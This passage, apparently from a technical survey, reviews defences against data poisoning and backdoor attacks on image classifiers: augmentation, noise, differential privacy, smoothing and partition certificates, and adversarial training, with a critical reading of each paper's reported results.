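The 9-point accuracy gain from CutMix highlighted in the paper's abstract is the rise from 85% to 94% with 5,000 poisons. The poisons had lowered the baseline's accuracy. When every training image in a class carries the patch, the model learns to recognise the patch instead of the class, and it then fails on that class's ordinary test images, which are a tenth of the test set. The baseline reached 94% with 500 poisons, so the gain is probably not due to the baseline having too little ordinary augmentation.

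Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) give the same explanation in *DP-InstaHide* and add that CutMix brought accuracy back to about the level of a model trained on clean data. So CutMix undid damage from the attack, and with 500 poisons it raised accuracy by only a point. They also averaged over 20 runs instead of four, and CutMix then looked better as a defence, with a poison success rate of 14.1% for 5,000 poisons and 7.0% for 500.

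The second experiment in the 2020 paper used an attack called Witches' Brew. The attacker makes barely visible changes to 500 correctly labelled images, 1% of the training set, so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. The changes make the gradients of these images resemble the gradient of the chosen image with a wrong label. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the changes using a model trained with it.

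| Defence | Poison success | Poison success, adaptive attacker | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | – |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 0.4 |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 0.6 |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 4.6 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 6.0 |
| Noise added to gradients | 1% | 40% | 10.5 |

The comparison is fair because the baseline had standard augmentation. Cutout, CutMix and mixup lowered accuracy by about half a point, but the adaptive attacker, who knew about the defence, still succeeded at least 60% of the time. The two augmentations that cut the ordinary attack's success rate to 5% lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 points. Contrary to the paper's title, these results show a trade-off between accuracy and protection. Each success rate comes from about 20 runs, so one run changes it by about five points, and small differences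 between defences mean little. CutMix's better result against the adaptive attacker may be chance.

Borgnia and colleagues label the last row DP-SGD, but according to the appendix of *DP-InstaHide*, their version clipped the gradient of the whole batch. That doesn't limit any single example's share of the gradient, so the row is weak evidence about properly private training.

The defence also had some effect when a much smaller share of the data was poisoned. On ImageNet, the attacker altered about 130 of more than a million images and succeeded in nine of ten runs. Mixup reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 50%, and four-way mixup reduced it to 30%.

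### "Friendly" noise

Witches' Brew depends on precise changes to individual pixels, so a little extra noise may spoil it. The difficulty is to add enough noise to disrupt the poisons without hiding what the model needs to learn. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, first train the model for five epochs. For each image, they then look for the largest change that barely affects the model's output:

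$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\zeta}\; D_{KL}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2$$

The first term measures how much the output changes, and the second rewards larger noise. The noise can change each pixel by at most ζ, which is 16 of the 255 brightness levels. This "friendly" noise stays the same for the rest of training, and the program adds fresh random noise of similar size at every step.

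Against Witches' Brew with 500 poisons, the defence lowered poison success from 75% to 0% and accuracy from 93.50% to 91.52%. The 0% comes from 20 trials, so the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. The optimised friendly noise may not have been necessary, because random noise drawn uniformly from a range of up to 32 levels also stopped every attack when used alone, and left accuracy at 91.61%. Friendly noise was more useful when combined with other kinds of random noise, which lowered accuracy by about four points on their own.

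A backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent was harder to stop. Again with 500 poisons, the defence cut its success rate from 83.48% to 21.52%, while accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Strong augmentation lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points but left the success rate at 69.75%. Liu and colleagues argue that attackers can't adapt to the defence because there are too many possible noise patterns to plan for. When they simulated attackers who tried to adapt, poison success was about 31%. Results varied so much between poisoned datasets that this increase could be due to chance.

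The accuracy loss was much larger when developers reused an existing network and trained only its last layer. With 500 poisoned examples, the defence lowered the success rates of two attacks from 100% to 35% and 30%, but accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points. This may be because the fixed layers could not adapt to noisy images.

In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the defence appeared to raise accuracy from 87.61% to 90.82% because the undefended model was a weak baseline, trained without crops and flips.

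### From mixing and noise to a formal guarantee

None of these results rules out a better attack. *DP-InstaHide* therefore combines mixing with noise that allows a differential privacy guarantee. It averages k randomly chosen images and adds Laplace noise of scale σ to every pixel. The Laplace distribution is bell-like with a sharp peak. The proof first rescales the data so that the absolute pixel differences between any two examples add up to at most 1. It then compares the blends that a dataset of n examples can produce with and without one particular example.

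A blend includes that example with probability k/n. If it does, the example makes up only 1/k of the average, so swapping it for another moves the average by at most 1/k. With Laplace noise, a shift of that size changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/(kσ)). For T blends, this gives

$$\epsilon = T\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{k}{n}\big(e^{1/(k\sigma)}-1\big)\Big)$$

The guarantee covers the blended dataset, so it also covers any model trained on that dataset. Ma and colleagues' theorem then converts ε into a limit on how much poisoned examples can affect the model.

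Borgnia and colleagues state that blending k images makes the guarantee at least k times stronger. This holds for a simpler upper limit in the paper, T/(kσ), but not always for the full formula. With 50,000 examples, 50,000 blends and σ = 1, the full formula gives ε = 1.72 for noise without blending and 1.14 for four-way blending, an improvement by a factor of only 1.5. The simpler limit falls by a factor of four, from 50,000 to 12,500, but both values are too large to be useful. With less noise, blending helps by far more than the stated factor of k. At σ = 0.1, four-way blending lowers ε from about 18,000 to 45, although 45 is still no real protection.

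The rescaling is a bigger problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so two images can be up to 3,072 apart if each value runs from 0 to 1. In that worst case, σ = 1 means noise with a scale 3,072 times the full range from black to white, which would make the images unrecognisable. The experiments used noise of at most 32/255 of that range, so the formal ε is extremely large. The defence still worked in practice against one attack. MaxUp with noise of 16/255 completely stopped an adaptive Witches' Brew attack with 500 poisons, but the theorem provides almost no assurance beyond that result.

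### Smoothing over the training labels

Certificates are easier to obtain if the attacker can change only labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses a technique developed for noisy test inputs. In principle, a developer flips each training label with probability q, trains a model, classifies the test input, and repeats this many times. The final prediction is the majority result, and a few changed labels can't overturn a large enough majority.

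For two classes, let p be the share of these models that vote for the winner. The prediction can't change when an attacker flips r labels, provided that

$$r\,(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}\;\le\;-\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's flips shift the distribution of noisy training sets. The right side grows with the size of the majority. If 99% of the models agree, the formula certifies the prediction against 19 flipped labels when q = 0.4, but against none when q = 0.1. However, models trained with 40% of the labels flipped are less accurate and less likely to reach 99% agreement. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) applies a broader family of divergences to backdoors.

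Training thousands of models for each certificate would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid it by using least squares on fixed image features, which can come from a network trained without labels. The score of a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$\text{score}=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$$

with labels of 0 or 1 and a threshold of 1/2. The weight α is exactly the amount by which one label can change the score. Because the flips are independent, a standard inequality for sums gives a safe lower limit on p, and nobody has to train any noisy models. The certificate is therefore certain, whereas sampling would leave a small chance of error.

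*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) tests a smoothed classifier on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one. Its certified accuracy was 75% against attackers who flip 4% of the training labels, or about 520 of 13,007. This means that it classified 75% of test inputs correctly and with a certificate that flipping that many labels would not change the prediction. The same number of flips made the undefended classifier worse than guessing. A certificate does not guarantee that a prediction is correct, so a lender could prove that nobody had manipulated a loan refusal by flipping a few labels, even if the refusal was a mistake.

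### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against attackers who can insert, delete or alter whole examples. It divides the training set among k models, so that each example is used to train only one, and predicts the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each image to a model from the image alone, for instance by the sum of its pixel values. If the rule used an image's position in the file, inserting one image could move all the later ones to different models. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each model's examples and fix its random seed.

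Suppose that 50 models each train on 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. For one test image, 32 models vote for the leading class, 14 for the runner-up and four for other classes. Inserting or deleting a training image changes one model. At worst that model switches from the leader to the runner-up, which cuts the lead of 18 votes by two. After eight changes the vote is 24 to 22, and after nine it is 23 to 23. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the prediction survives nine changes if the leader has the lower number and eight otherwise. In general, the number of changes that class c survives is

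$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where n is the number of votes for a class, and the term in the inner brackets adds one vote if the rival would win a tie. A lead of three votes is always enough to survive one insertion or deletion. Altering an image can affect two models, because the altered version may go to a different one. It therefore counts as a deletion plus an insertion, and the certificate in this example covers only four altered images.

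The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for digits, small photographs and German traffic signs. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
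| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Ordinary networks reached 92% to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Borgnia and colleagues' experiments. Using 50 models therefore probably lowers accuracy by more than 20 points, although some of the gap may come from the different network design. In return, half of the test images are certified against nine changes. Witches' Brew alters 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes, so these certificates do not protect against an attack of that size.

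Accuracy falls because each model gets so little data. With 1,000 images, a CIFAR-10 model has only about 100 examples of each class. Voting recovers some of the accuracy because different models make different mistakes, but it can't recover a pattern that most of the models never saw. If a rare group has only one example, that example trains one model and directly affects one vote in 50. A group of ten examples reaches at most ten models, which is usually too few to win the vote. This is a direct instance of the minimum group size from the long-tail argument.

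The number of models also limits the certificates, since with k models no prediction can be certified against more than k/2 changes. Adding models raises this limit but makes each model weaker. On MNIST, where 20 images are enough to learn something useful, going from 1,200 to 3,000 models certified predictions against more changes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models made both the certificates and the accuracy worse.

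#### When only the labels are in doubt

If developers trust the images and doubt only the labels, much of this loss disappears. Every model can then use features learned from all the images without labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each with 50 labels, Levine and Feizi reached a clean accuracy of 89.02% and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels. A special version for handwritten 1s and 7s had 95.5% accuracy and certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips out of 13,007 labels. The features probably separate most 1s from 7s before any labels are used. These guarantees don't cover an attacker who also alters the images.

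#### Dividing the data by date

Certificates that count poisons are of limited use if an attacker can post as many as they like online. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the length of the attack instead. They train a new model in each period on data from the last n periods, and the latest k models vote. An attack that lasts τ periods can then affect at most

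$$\tau+n-1$$

models, however many examples it plants. If every model trains on two months of data, a one-month attack affects two votes.

The guarantee requires reliable dates, because an attacker who can backdate poisoned examples can affect older models. Wang and Feizi built a test from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months, about 2,700 a month. Most news categories appear in only some of the months, so many of the voting models may have had no examples of a category that appears in current headlines. Splitting by date could therefore reduce accuracy more than splitting at random.

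### Certificates for a single model

Newer methods certify a single model without dividing its data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range of possible values for each parameter during ordinary training. At first, each range contains only the starting value. At every step, the program calculates the smallest and largest gradient that each example could have for any parameters within the ranges. It then widens the ranges enough to cover even the worst possible changes to a stated number of examples. If every choice of parameters within the final ranges gives the same prediction, that prediction is certified.

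This adds less than twice the computation of normal training, but the ranges can become far too wide. The program picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to use the same poisoned examples for all of them. The excess width builds up over many steps, so useful certificates often require larger batches or fewer epochs.

Sosnin and colleagues measured the excess on 128 artificial points, using a classifier with 10 parameters and an attacker who could flip one label. The fast method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7, while an exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3. They also trained the classifier once for each possible flip, and for each parameter at least one flip reached the edge of the exact range. The exact ranges were therefore no wider than necessary on this small dataset, where one wrong label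 could visibly move the decision boundary.

On MNIST with flipped labels, partition-and-vote certified more predictions than the fast method at every attack size tested, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the fast method took a few seconds. The fast method did better when most of the model stayed fixed. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a classifier for eye scans, in batches of 6,000 images. The certified accuracy fell to the original model's level only when an attacker could mislabel at least 600 images per batch.

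*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the poisoning, the whole training run and the test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives both the most damaging attack and an exact certificate, which can't miss a safe prediction. The experiments used only linear models. With 100 training points, the solver could prove the exact answer within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. With more flipped labels, its certificates were still valid but may have been too pessimistic. Faster methods certified nothing on these small datasets.

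Both kinds of calculation assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed data order, so their guarantees apply to only one training run. A different random seed could still change the prediction.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest number of label changes that would let some linear classifier fit all the labels and give a test input the class an attacker wants. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so they calculate upper and lower limits on this number instead. With 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, the upper limit averaged 10.8 labels and the lower limit 0.03. Changing two labels was enough for a linear classifier to classify one 0 as a 4.

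The gap between the limits is usually wide, and the average lower limit was below one label for 11 of the 15 datasets. The upper limit shows only that a suitable classifier exists, which training may not produce. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels and retrained on the digits, they got the attacker's class only 17% of the time. The lower limit doesn't certify most trained models, because it applies only to classifiers that fit every label, and trained models often misclassify some of their training examples.

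## Adversarial training against altered inputs

Standard adversarial training prepares a model for attackers who alter its inputs after training, for example by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice. It is a leading way to make neural networks robust, but in most tests it has made them depend more on individual training examples. However, it does stop some kinds of poisoning.

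### The objective and the search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, look for parameters that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le r} L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i,\,\theta)$$

Here δ is the change to an input and r is the budget, the most that any single pixel value may change. The label stays the same. For CIFAR-10 the budget is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

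Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so the program searches for a harmful change by projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then shifts every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget:

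$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta,y,\theta)),\,-r,\,r\big)$$

After perhaps ten of these steps, the program updates the parameters as in ordinary training, but with the altered images δ* in place of the originals:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i^*,\,y_i,\,\theta_t)$$

With ten search steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

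Adversarial training aims to make one model give the same answer for two similar inputs. Leave-one-out influence compares the answers that two models, one trained with an example and one without it, give for the same input. A model can be robust to small changes in its inputs and still depend heavily on individual training examples. Suppose it gives a lone training example's label to every input within a certain distance of that example. No small change to the example will alter the prediction, but training without the example could change the predicted label for the whole region.

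### More predictions change when one example leaves

Black and Fredrikson repeated their leave-one-out experiments with standard adversarial training on four of their five datasets, excluding the face dataset. They used PGD and a variant called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for differences between the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. They again removed one example at a time and counted the predictions that changed under at least one of 100 removals.

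PGD and TRADES both roughly doubled the share of unstable predictions on most datasets, and the share nearly tripled on the credit data. On the census data, it rose from about 10% to about 25% with PGD. On the brain recordings, TRADES increased instability but PGD did not. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to five times as many affected points, but the detailed discussion of the results doesn't support it, so a factor of two to three is the safer estimate.

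PGD lowered clean accuracy by 12 points on the clothing pictures, by one to two points on the credit and census data, and not at all on the brain recordings. TRADES lowered it by only about one point on the clothing pictures. So models can become much less stable without losing much accuracy.

Black and Fredrikson also tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's predictions for them. In the abstract, they write that smoothing and adversarial training have "opposite effects", which suggests that smoothing helps. But in the introduction they say that it tends to have no effect, and in the conclusion that it "often mildly mitigates" the problem. Their detailed results show little difference on most datasets, so the evidence supports at most a small benefit.

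One would expect a small effect, because smoothing an input averages one model's predictions over a small region, while removing a training example can move the decision boundary much further than the noise reaches. Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificates against flipped labels use the same mathematics but add the noise to the training labels, so they can limit the effect of changes to the training data.

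### Membership inference becomes easier

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether robust models reveal more about who was in their training data. Half of the examples they tested came from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They report the membership inference advantage,

$$\text{advantage}=2\times(\text{share of correct guesses}-0.5),$$

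which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing.

Song and colleagues' simplest attack applies a threshold to the model's confidence in the correct label, much like the earlier attack based on low loss. They also devised an attack for robust models, which first alters the image to reduce this confidence and then applies the threshold. They chose the best threshold for each attack, so the results are for a well-informed attacker. The table shows their results for PGD training on CIFAR-10.

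| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Correct guesses, original images | Correct guesses, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.01% | 57.43% | 50.86% |
| 2/255 | 93.74% | 64.48% | 66.54% |
| 4/255 | 91.19% | 69.44% | 72.43% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 74.89% | 75.67% |

With the largest budget, the advantage was about 3.5 times that of the ordinary model, and clean accuracy was almost eight points lower. Even the smallest budget more than doubled the advantage, though it lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points.

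The paper's largest increase in the advantage, 4.5 times, comes from a different defence and a much smaller dataset of 1,900 face photographs. That defence trains on a proven upper limit for the loss across all allowed changes, instead of searching for one harmful change. It lowered clean accuracy from 98.25% to 85.80%. On the same photographs, adversarial training with a search raised the advantage by up to 3.2 times.

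On clothing pictures, most of the extra leakage appeared only when the attacker altered the images. PGD training raised the share of the attacker's guesses that were correct from 57.12% to 58.32% with the original images, but to 64.49% with altered ones. A privacy test that uses only ordinary inputs could therefore miss most of the extra leakage.

Song and colleagues also retrained CIFAR-10 models after removing ten examples, one from each class. They did this six times and measured how much the model's confidence on each removed example changed. It changed more for the robust model. Because the ten examples were removed together, these are not exact leave-one-out results, but for each example, the other nine came from different classes and probably had little effect.

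### Fitting a neighbourhood around every example

Standard adversarial training requires a model to give the right label for each training image, as in ordinary training, and also for every slightly altered version of it. Song and colleagues compare this to adding many "virtual training points" around each real one. If an image resembles nothing else in the data, it alone determines the label of the altered versions around it, so the model must use more of its capacity to fit that one image.

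Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, show with a simple classifier why this affects unusual examples most. If an example lies a distance d on the correct side of the decision boundary, its pull on the parameters is proportional to

$$1-\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{d}},$$

ignoring differences in the size of the inputs. A harmful change of size r moves the example closer to the boundary and replaces d with d − r. With r = 1, an easy example at d = 5 goes from a pull of 0.007 to 0.018. A hard one at d = 0.5 goes from 0.38 to 0.62, which is a far larger increase. The search for harmful changes thus gives hard examples even more influence over training than they already had.

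The network can fit these neighbourhoods without learning a rule that works for new images. Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified 96% of altered training images correctly but only 47% of altered test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call the underlying problem robust overfitting. After a certain point, more training keeps lowering the loss on altered training images but raises it on altered test images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on altered test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the program first reduced the step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

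Lee and colleagues link this overfitting to hard examples. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often models misclassified them during training and tracked the 10,000 hardest. Accuracy on altered test images began to fall just as the model started to fit altered versions of these hard images. Accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed at that point, so the drop in test accuracy seems to come from memorising the hard ones.

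Lee and colleagues then removed the 10,000 hardest images, a fifth of the training set, and trained again. Accuracy on altered test images rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead left clean accuracy almost unchanged. This fits the long-tail argument, because the model learned something useful about ordinary test images from the hard images. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model was learning patterns that help with ordinary images but that an attacker can easily disrupt.

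Overfitting doesn't fully explain the instability. Black and Fredrikson's PGD model for the census data was about as accurate on test data as on training data, yet its predictions were far less stable than the ordinary model's. They suggest that requiring consistent predictions in every direction around each example makes the decision boundary more sensitive to individual examples, but they did not test this explanation directly.

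#### Limiting the extra memorisation

Song and colleagues found that methods that reduce robust overfitting can also make membership inference harder. They added a regulariser that makes the model's outputs for original and altered images more alike on average. On the clothing pictures, this lowered the share of correct membership guesses from 64.49% to 51.49%, below the 57.12% for an ordinary model, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.88% to 86.98%. The regulariser helped less on the face photographs, where the attacker's advantage was still 2.3 times that for the ordinary model.

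Some robust models leaked little about their training data because they fit it poorly. Three defences with proven limits on the loss brought the attacker close to random guessing on the clothing pictures, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 74% to 86%, compared with 92% for ordinary training. Song and colleagues leave open whether future methods could provide robustness without the extra leakage.

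Early stopping takes less computation. Rice and colleagues found that it matched nearly all the gains in robustness from newer adversarial training methods, and that of the other remedies for overfitting, only adding unlabelled data did better on its own. They did not measure membership inference or changed predictions, but since the model fits the hard examples late in training, stopping earlier should also reduce its dependence on them.

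### Small changes to every training image

The results are much better when an attacker slightly alters the training images. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies delusive attacks, in which the attacker changes every training image by a small amount, leaves the labels correct, and tries to make the model inaccurate on ordinary images.

Standard adversarial training works here because the original images are still close by. If the attacker moved each image by at most r, the original lies within a distance r of the altered version. A model that gives the right label everywhere within that distance must be right on the original too. Tao and colleagues prove that, for any model f,

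$$\text{risk}(f,\mathcal D)\;\le\;\text{adversarial risk}(f,\hat{\mathcal D}),$$

where 𝒟 is the original data distribution, 𝒟̂ is the altered one, and adversarial risk is the average loss after the worst change within the budget. The bound holds only if the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. It also concerns whole distributions, so a model that merely memorises its training images gets little benefit from it.

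An artificial task from the paper shows how an attacker can exploit weak features. Each input has one strong feature, which averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features that average ±0.01. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier uses all the features and is about 92% accurate. If the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 towards the wrong class, the best classifier for the altered data treats the weak features as evidence for the opposite class, and it is only 50% accurate on ordinary data. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 teaches a linear classifier to ignore features that such a small change could reverse, so it relies on the strong feature alone and is about 84% accurate with or without the attack.

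The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Tao and colleagues altered all 50,000 training images by up to 8/255 in six ways. Ordinary training on the clean images gave 94.62% accuracy, but training on the altered images gave between 9.40% and 61.35%. PGD training gave 85.18% with the clean images and between 82.84% and 86.74% with the altered ones. Adding random noise of the same maximum size during training barely helped, so PGD's search for harmful changes was essential.

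This defence lowers accuracy by about 9.4 points if nobody has attacked the data. That loss is worthwhile if an attacker controls the whole dataset, but probably not if only a few images are at risk. In a separate test on photographs of house numbers, adding unaltered images to the altered ones improved the accuracy of ordinary training, which suggests that this kind of attack is less effective when it alters only part of the data.

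### When it strengthens backdoors

Adversarial training has given less favourable results against backdoors. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small sticker in the corner of some training images from one class and left their labels unchanged. They then measured how often adding the sticker to test images from other classes made the model assign them to that class.

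| Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Poison success, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Poison success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 17.2% | 98.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 64.1% | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 3.9% | 55.5% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, the defended model lost almost 17 points of accuracy and became far easier to backdoor. Weng and colleagues describe the poisoned images as 5% of training examples, all from the target class, but a single ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of the dataset. They probably mean 5% of that class, which would be about 65 images on ImageNet and 250 on CIFAR-10. At a 1% rate, or about 50 CIFAR-10 images if that reading is right, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time with ordinary training and 88.9% with adversarial training.

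Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each model uses. Adversarial training discourages the model from using faint patterns that a small change could erase. A high-contrast sticker survives such changes, and it is a reliable clue to the label because it appears only in the target class. The paper was published at NeurIPS 2020, whose reviewers preferred this narrower claim about triggers that match the label over the claim that there is a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

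The stronger backdoor may also be easier to remove after training. One defence reconstructs likely triggers from the finished model and trains the model to ignore them. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a watermark trigger from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained model, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one. The difference may not be due to adversarial training alone, because the ordinary model had trained on mislabelled poisons and the adversarially trained model on correctly labelled ones.

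### The type of change matters

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that how adversarial training affects a model's vulnerability to backdoors depends on the trigger and on which changes the model trains against. The introduction to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) repeats the more general observation that robust models may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

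An experiment with 250 stickered images in CIFAR-10 confirmed Weng and colleagues' result. As the pixel budget rose to 12/255, the sticker became more effective, and its success rate reached 100%. At 16/255 the success rate fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

Spatial adversarial training worked much better against stickers. It searches for small, harmful movements of pixels instead of changes in their brightness, and these movements distort the sticker's shape. It did not reliably stop a faint picture blended over the whole image, but training with small changes in brightness did. The table compares each method with random changes that lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

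| Trigger and number of poisons | Training | Clean accuracy | Poison success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, 250 | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Sticker, 250 | Spatial adversarial training | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Sticker, 250 | Random pixel movements | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended picture, 2,500 | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture, 2,500 | Adversarial training, budget 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
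| Blended picture, 2,500 | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

Both defences did far better than random changes, but they lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points. Tao and colleagues' theorem does not cover the result for the blended picture, because these poisons had false labels.

A developer won't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with brightness changes of up to 2/255. Against seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 or 2,500 poisoned examples, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44% and clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.1 was worse on both measures, with a 75.51% attack success rate and 70.74% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the combined method lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, and one attack using a blended pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

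Gao and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat adversarial training, using about 500 poisons. It succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 48.68% against ordinary training. They think the attack failed because the optimisation problem was too hard to solve well, so a better method might succeed. In the longer journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), spatial training also failed against stickers when 10% of the training images, about 5,000, were mislabelled poisons.

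### Why one missing example is different

The poisoning experiments all involved many altered images, from dozens to the entire training set, so the defence's success in them doesn't conflict with Black and Fredrikson's finding that removing one example changes more predictions. The defence stops a delusive attack because the model learns to ignore the small changes the attack makes. Removing an example takes its whole neighbourhood out of the training data, which isn't a small change to an input.

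Tao and colleagues define the distance between two datasets as the furthest that any example has to move to turn one into the other. The distance is infinite if a label has to change. Moving all 50,000 images by 8/255 is a small change by this measure. Removing one image is a larger change if its nearest neighbour in the same class is further away than that, as it usually is for rare examples. A single mislabelled poison can put the dataset infinitely far from the original. Then the theorem gives no guarantee, and adversarial training makes the model fit the wrong label throughout the poison's neighbourhood.

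## Adversarial training against simulated poisons

Standard adversarial training alters each training image to raise the model's loss on that image, whereas a poison changes the model's prediction for some other image. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) therefore adapts the method to imitate poisons. At every training step, the program attacks the current batch of images, then trains the model to give the right answers despite the attack.

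### How the defence works

Suppose an attacker wants the model to give a target image x_t the wrong label y_adv. The attacker alters some training images x_p so that a model trained on them has a low loss for that wrong label:

$$\min_{x_p}\; L\big(x_t,\,y_{\text{adv}},\,\theta(x_p)\big)$$

Here θ(x_p) stands for the parameters that training on the poisoned data produces. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every possible change to the images, so attackers use shortcuts. Witches' Brew uses gradient matching, which looks for small changes δ that minimise

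$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(x_t,y_{\text{adv}},\theta),\;\sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i+\delta_i,y_i,\theta)\Big)$$

When the two gradients point the same way, a training step that fits the correctly labelled poisons also pushes the model towards the wrong label for the target.

A developer can run the same attack during training. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Put each image at random into a "poison" part, with probability s, or a "target" part.
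2. Pick a wrong label for the stand-in targets. With gradient matching, this is the most common label in the poison part, because real attackers usually take their poisons from the class they want the model to predict.
3. Alter the images in the poison part, within a fixed budget, so that training on them would push the model towards the wrong label for the stand-in targets.
4. Put the two parts back together with their original labels, and update the parameters on the whole batch.

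The simulated attack takes only five search steps, compared with 240 for the real attacks in the experiments. But it has the advantage of using the exact model at that moment in training, while an attacker has to prepare poisons in advance with a substitute model.

The developer doesn't need trusted data and doesn't need to know which images are poisoned or what the real target is. The stand-in targets are random images, redrawn for every batch, so the model learns to resist this kind of poisoning for images in general. But the developer has to choose how large a change to train against, and nothing guarantees protection against larger ones.

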